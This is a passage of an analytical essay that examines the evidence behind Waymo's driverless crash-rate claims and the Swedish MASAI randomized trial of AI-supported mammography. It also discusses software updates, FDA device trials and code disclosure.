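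The count of 183 crashes is partly due to chance. Waymo uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, which gives a 95% interval of about 157 to 212 crashes, or a reduction of 79% to 85%. The human crash data add almost no chance error because they cover billions of miles.

The serious-injury figure is much less precise, because it is based on about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The same method puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count could also rise.

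### Changing the human rate

The interval of 79% to 85% treats the corrections to the human rate as exact. Removing them shows how much depends on them:

| Human injury-crash rate | Per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the location adjustment | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either | 1.99 | 66% |

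(The second and fourth rows use the size of the location adjustment in 2024, which may have changed since.)

All three alternatives fall outside the published interval, so the choice of human crash rate affects the result more than chance does. Even without any corrections, Waymo's rate is a third of the human one. The location adjustment seems well justified. The correction for unreported crashes is less well supported, because it is a national estimate based partly on a telephone survey, and Waymo accepts that under-reporting may differ between cities.

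Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, offers some evidence on newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

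Professional drivers might also be a fairer comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had a lower crash rate than human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but the study had only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says no public data would support such a comparison across many kinds of crash.

### An independent count

The most thorough outside check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases in which a person was driving or no real crash had taken place. They then read the remaining 736 reports, from all companies, and judged whether a reasonable person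 would have called the police. They assumed that someone would have called if an airbag deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. The rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The 68% includes crashes that injured nobody, so it is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%.

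Judging the reports by hand leaves room for error, but probably not enough to overturn the result. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so to erase the difference, the researchers would have had to leave out about 136 crashes by mistake, more than twice as many as they counted. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar standard. It classed 27% of the reports as at least possibly worth a call to the police, compared with 22% for IIHS. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, the reduction would still be about 60%.

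*Rise of the machines* reports in its abstract that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. That probably explains why rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement on Waymo's page, since a careful driver can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

The two sets of figures differ most for San Francisco. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its best result in any city. Waymo says California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers look safer than they are in the IIHS comparison. Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggests inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. But Los Angeles is in California too, and IIHS found a 71% reduction there, so San Francisco's records would have to be unusually poor to explain the difference.

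Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco also depends heavily on the high human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates it uses are 6.71 and 2.49. Measured against the human rate for Los Angeles, its San Francisco reduction would be 73%.

Both comparisons leave out driving conditions that may be harder for Waymo. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's taxis did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

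### Empty cars

A Waymo driving to pick up a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the 167 driverless crashes in this part of the analysis, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, 44% of crashes injured someone, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

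Jang's figures allow a correction to Waymo's claim. If Waymo's cars had always carried someone, and injuries had risen in the ratio of 44 to 28, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be 72%. The correction is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times from trips without them.

Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and it makes the airbag figure a better measure of how well the software drives than the injury figure. The injury figure is still relevant to the public, since fewer people are hurt when seats are empty.

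### What outsiders can recompute

Waymo offers four files for download, which cover most of the calculation but not all of it:

| Part of the calculation | What Waymo publishes | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Federal report number, date, location and type of outcome for each | Yes, against the federal reports |
| Miles | Totals by city and for areas of about half a square mile | Only the arithmetic |
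| Human rate | Human crashes and mileage for the same small areas | Yes, with state records |
| Airbags in other vehicles, force of each impact | Waymo's conclusions | Only partly, because some rest on its video and sensor records |
| Driving software | Not released | No |

The mileage is the weakest part of the evidence, because IIHS also relied on Waymo for it. However, Waymo's true injury-crash rate would match the human rate only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold. The crash count is harder to manipulate, since NHTSA can investigate a company that fails to report crashes.

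Outsiders have already improved the figures. In October 2024 Waymo thanked two readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, whose questions had led to some of its changes. Waymo had been leaving out crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, and including them added a few crashes to its count. In the same release, the location adjustment raised the human crash rate by 29%, which more than offset the effect of the added crashes on Waymo's comparison with human drivers. The files include the comparison with and without the adjustment, so readers can decide whether to accept it.

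### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. At first, companies had to report any damage, even a scraped undercarriage.

Since an amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report a crash that injures nobody and causes $1,000 of damage or less, unless only one vehicle was involved or the automated car struck another vehicle. They must still report crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, so the change doesn't affect Waymo's main figures. But no records of human drivers' crashes follow the same rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing the total number of crashes.

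The order does not require companies to report mileage. The reports can also mislead readers who don't know how companies fill them in. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were listed as having no driver, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because companies tow cars that are barely damaged but can't resume driving on their own.

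IIHS considers reading every crash report by hand unsustainable as fleets grow, and wants a national system that collects mileage and crashes in a standard form. Language models can read the reports faster, but the companies write the descriptions, and Jang's model tended to follow the company's account. Of 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way.

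### The RAVE checklist

RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) is a 2024 checklist for studies like Waymo's. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), researchers using it should count the same kinds of crash for both groups and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Adding 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when the starting figure is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter when the starting figure is 750,000.

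Waymo's researchers wrote the checklist with outsiders, including Eric Teoh, who later led the IIHS study. They also assessed their own work against it. The advice is sensible, but Waymo's compliance with it is weaker evidence than the IIHS recount, which could have produced a different result.

### Tesla and other companies

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Tesla is also testing driverless cars, but IIHS says Waymo is the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage. Researchers can read Tesla's crash reports, but without its mileage they can't calculate a crash rate or tell whether, say, 20 crashes would be an excellent record or a terrible one. Figures for cars with a human supervisor can't replace the missing data, because they measure the person and the software together.

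Waymo's crash record isn't evidence of another company's safety either. In the 2024 comparison with Uber drivers, Cruise's crash rate was significantly higher than the human drivers' rate.

### Old and new versions of the software

As with Epic's sepsis model, outsiders could test Waymo's system from its results without seeing the code. But most of Waymo's figures combine every version of the software since driverless service began, so they are only indirect evidence about the version now on the road.

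A new version that doubled the injury-crash rate would cause about 27 such crashes in 20 million miles instead of 13 or 14, and anyone with the mileage for that version could see the difference. Serious-injury crashes are so rare that if their rate doubled, another 271 million miles would produce about six instead of three, which could easily be chance.

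## The Swedish mammography trial: strong evidence about a closed system

Analysts comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers had to correct for differences in where they drove, because trips weren't assigned at random. Medical researchers can avoid most such corrections with a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients get the new method. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report such a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial, MASAI, provides some of the best evidence for any medical AI system, even though the software is a commercial product with private code.

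### How the trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe.

In the other group, a program called Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to the trial's public registry record, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the program's marks on suspicious spots, and they decided which women to recall for more tests. By default they recalled the 1% with the highest risk, except for obvious false alarms.

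About a tenth of mammograms get each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. The rule should therefore require about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Neither the women nor the nurses who took the images knew which group each woman was in. The radiologists did know, and they may have read more carefully when they had no second reader to rely on, which could explain some of the effect.

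The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a reprint of the journal's press release, and the rates come from Gommers and colleagues.

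| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What "non-inferior" means

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but a gap of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates and the upper end of its 95% interval are

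$$\frac{82/53{,}043}{93/52{,}872} \approx 0.88 \qquad\qquad 0.88 \times e^{1.96\sqrt{1/82 + 1/93}} \approx 1.18$$

The lower end is 0.65, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The researchers designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This is sensible when the new method has another advantage, in this case much less work for radiologists. They set the limit at 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the whole confidence interval was below 1.20. That allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one per 2,800. The rule was in the public registry by March 2024, before follow-up ended, so the team could not have chosen it to suit the final result.

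AI-supported reading narrowly met the trial's target. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been 1.21, too high to meet it.

The trial therefore supports the claim that radiologists using AI can do 44% less reading without a large increase in interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces the number of these cancers. A trial would need roughly 570,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

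The press release's headline overstates the evidence by saying that AI-supported screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced cancers. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the control group, but the same formula gives an interval from 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive.

### Where the higher sensitivity came from

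The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have come to light within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76.

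Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared later or not at all. Finding a dangerous cancer years early may save a woman's life, while finding one that would never have harmed her leads to needless treatment. Both count as successes in the sensitivity figure. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%, and about two-thirds of the improvement would have remained.

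An expert panel takes the more hopeful view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, though a small invasive tumour can also grow too slowly to do harm. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if AI found dangerous cancers sooner, fewer should turn up in those women later.

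### What outsiders can obtain

| Part of the study | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Transpara | A commercial product, which some researchers have run on their own images |
| How it calculates the score | An outline, but not the company's table for converting its findings into a score from 1 to 10 |
| Training data | A summary: more than 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries |
| Trial plan | A public record of the groups, outcomes and rule for success |
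| Results | Totals for each group |
| Individual women's records | No plan to share them, though the team might in future collaborations |

*Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* cites a personal communication as evidence that the conversion table exists, so even basic facts about the program can be hard to find in print.

Readers can assess the trial's main result without seeing the code. Outsiders read code partly to check for leakage, but the trial's design already prevents it. When Transpara scored a mammogram, nobody knew whether the woman would develop an interval cancer, so the answer could not have leaked into the program. Random assignment also made the two groups alike in age, health and everything else, apart from chance differences.

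The women's records would be more useful for checking the trial. Anyone can recalculate the ratio of 0.88 from the totals, but without the records, outsiders can't check how the team classified each cancer or whether the four sites had similar results. The public plan and the funding from the Swedish government and cancer organisations give some reason to trust the researchers.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the program's marks, the choice between one reader and two, and the default recall of the riskiest 1%. Researchers couldn't separate them by examining the code either; they would need a trial with more groups.

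### A newer version of the software

The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, 13 months before the main results appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 past examinations from Norway and compared which ones got the top score of 10:

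| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

Under the Swedish rule, the new version would give 47 more of these cancers a second reader and require 642 extra readings. But 24 interval cancers and 11 cancers found at screening lost their top score of 10. Another 23 interval cancers rose to 10, so the total for interval cancers hardly changed.

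The last row shows that more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled got a 10 after the update. This could be a problem, because high scores might persuade radiologists to recall more healthy women. Larsen and colleagues could not measure this effect, because the radiologists had read these mammograms without AI. The update probably doesn't undo the trial's result, but nobody can assume that specificity would still be 98.5%.

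Regulators don't require a new trial for each update. Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.2* (2022), an extract from a US government record, describes how the manufacturer tested an earlier update on 10,690 past examinations to show that it was no worse than a device already on the market.

### Other countries and deaths

The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* acknowledges that American screening differs because one radiologist reads each examination, women come every year and many images are three-dimensional. An American clinic has no second reader to remove, so it would not get the saving that justified the non-inferiority design.

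Results from other countries are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations in Denmark after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomized, so other differences may explain part of these gains.

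Averaging results across countries doesn't solve the problem. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI with another Swedish study and a Korean one, and found 13% more cancers detected with AI, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. It advises against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions. In the other Swedish study AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in the Korean one it assisted a single radiologist. A clinic still has to test the software on its own patients, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model.

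The registry record does not list deaths as an outcome. Deaths from breast cancer are rarer than interval cancers in the first years after screening and take much longer to appear, so a trial of this size and length could not have measured an effect on them. The interval-cancer rate is a reasonable substitute because these cancers are harder to treat, but the trial does not show that AI reduces deaths.

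### How many authorized devices have a trial

Trials like MASAI are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, though its table lists four of the 34 as retrospective. Only three devices had trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. For another 28, the main outcome was accuracy or something similar.

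Most of the devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a trial.

The count of 34 is probably too low. The team matched devices to trials using the registration numbers in the FDA's public summary of each device, so they missed any trial whose number was not there. A summary written when a device is cleared is unlikely to list trials that finish years later, and some summaries were inaccessible.

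MASAI seems to be one of the missed trials. Transpara 1.7.0 appears in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, but the review lists no trials conducted in a single country outside the United States. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite MASAI's early results in their introduction. The trial's registry entry would not have helped them, because it lists the study as not involving an FDA-regulated device. Including MASAI would raise the count to 35 but might not add to the three, since interval cancers may not meet the review's definition of an outcome that matters to patients.

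Other counts are higher, though they use different definitions. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 22 of 521 devices had been tested in randomized trials and 148 in prospective studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found six randomized trials among 691 devices. The share with randomized evidence is therefore probably between 1% and 4%. Even if the review missed nine in ten outcome trials, about 98% of devices would still have no such trial.

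Abulibdeh and colleagues want outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients after a device is cleared. That may be enough for a device used on very ill patients, but in a screening trial of 2,000 women, only three or four would have interval cancers.

### Disclosure against trials

Haibe-Kains and colleagues, who objected that Google had not published its code, argue that science requires disclosure. Their best argument is that other researchers can read the code and find flaws that may otherwise appear only in a trial, after patients have depended on the system. Companies with closed products can also restrict what testers publish. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* compares four programs that predict a woman's risk of breast cancer, but it gives each an alias under agreements with the companies, so readers can't tell which did best.

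The MASAI trial answered an important question about patients without any published code, and publishing the code could not have answered it. Outsiders can also test a closed program on past mammograms before a trial begins, if the company lets them.

Kapoor and Narayanan support disclosure, but the leakage they found in civil war forecasting shows that open papers can still mislead when the analysis is wrong. Openness can make a result look checked when nobody has checked it, but it also let Kapoor and Narayanan find these errors. Their findings are therefore a good reason to pay people to check code, not to keep it private.

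The European panel thinks that MASAI confirms a role for AI in breast screening. ScreenPoint's chief executive goes further in ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT*, arguing that the question is no longer whether to use AI but how to bring it to women everywhere. The company has an obvious interest, but a strong argument supports this view. A trial measures what happens when doctors use the system, including when they ignore it or trust it too much, and the result holds whether or not anyone understands the program. The weakness is that the result applies to one version used in one way, while "women everywhere" includes Americans whose mammograms are read by only one radiologist.

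Abulibdeh and colleagues want more trials, but they also make the case that trials are too slow and costly for changing software. They warn that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends, as happened with Transpara, and that trials cost companies money without bringing much immediate return. The FDA in effect acts on this view when it accepts tests on past images for updates.

However, parts of MASAI were quick. It enrolled its women in 20 months, and the team published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 in 2023. The long wait was for interval cancers to appear, and no study of new patients can avoid that wait. A screening programme that already uses AI could also randomize women between the old and new versions of the software and learn within months whether the new version had raised recalls. This would add little cost because the programme would be screening the women anyway.

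### Four combinations

The four positions give different advice depending on whether a system is open and whether it has been through a trial:

| System | Example | Evidence that patients benefit | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, no trial | Google's breast-screening system in 2020 | None | Outsiders depend on the company |
| Open, no trial | An openly licensed model tested only on past images | None | Anyone can compare the versions |
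| Closed, with a trial | Transpara 1.7 | Good for the tested version and setting, though not on deaths | Outsiders need the company's permission to compare the versions |
| Open, with a trial | A trial of an openly licensed model | As good as the trial | Anyone can compare the versions or keep the tested one |

Judging systems mainly by disclosure means preferring the open system, which has not been tested in a trial, to Transpara. That is the right choice for a researcher who wants to build on the work, but it seems wrong for a clinic deciding how to read mammograms next month, because an open model with a high AUROC may still lead radiologists to worse decisions.

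The last two rows are nearly equal on the day the trial ends, as those who think a trial is enough would expect, but they differ once the next update arrives. A clinic with an open model can keep running the version from the trial for as long as it likes, which also answers much of the complaint that trials go out of date. With a closed product, the company decides when to withdraw that version.

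The warning about faulty analysis applies most to the open system without a trial, since people may trust its score mainly because its repository is public. The complaint that trials are slow is strongest for small updates and weakest for a system's first use on patients, when nobody yet knows how doctors will respond to it.

A clinic that buys a closed system can get some of the advantages of an open one through its contract. The contract could require the company to keep the tested version available until the clinic has run the new version on its own stored mammograms, as Larsen and colleagues did in Norway. It could also allow the clinic to publish the results under the product's real name.
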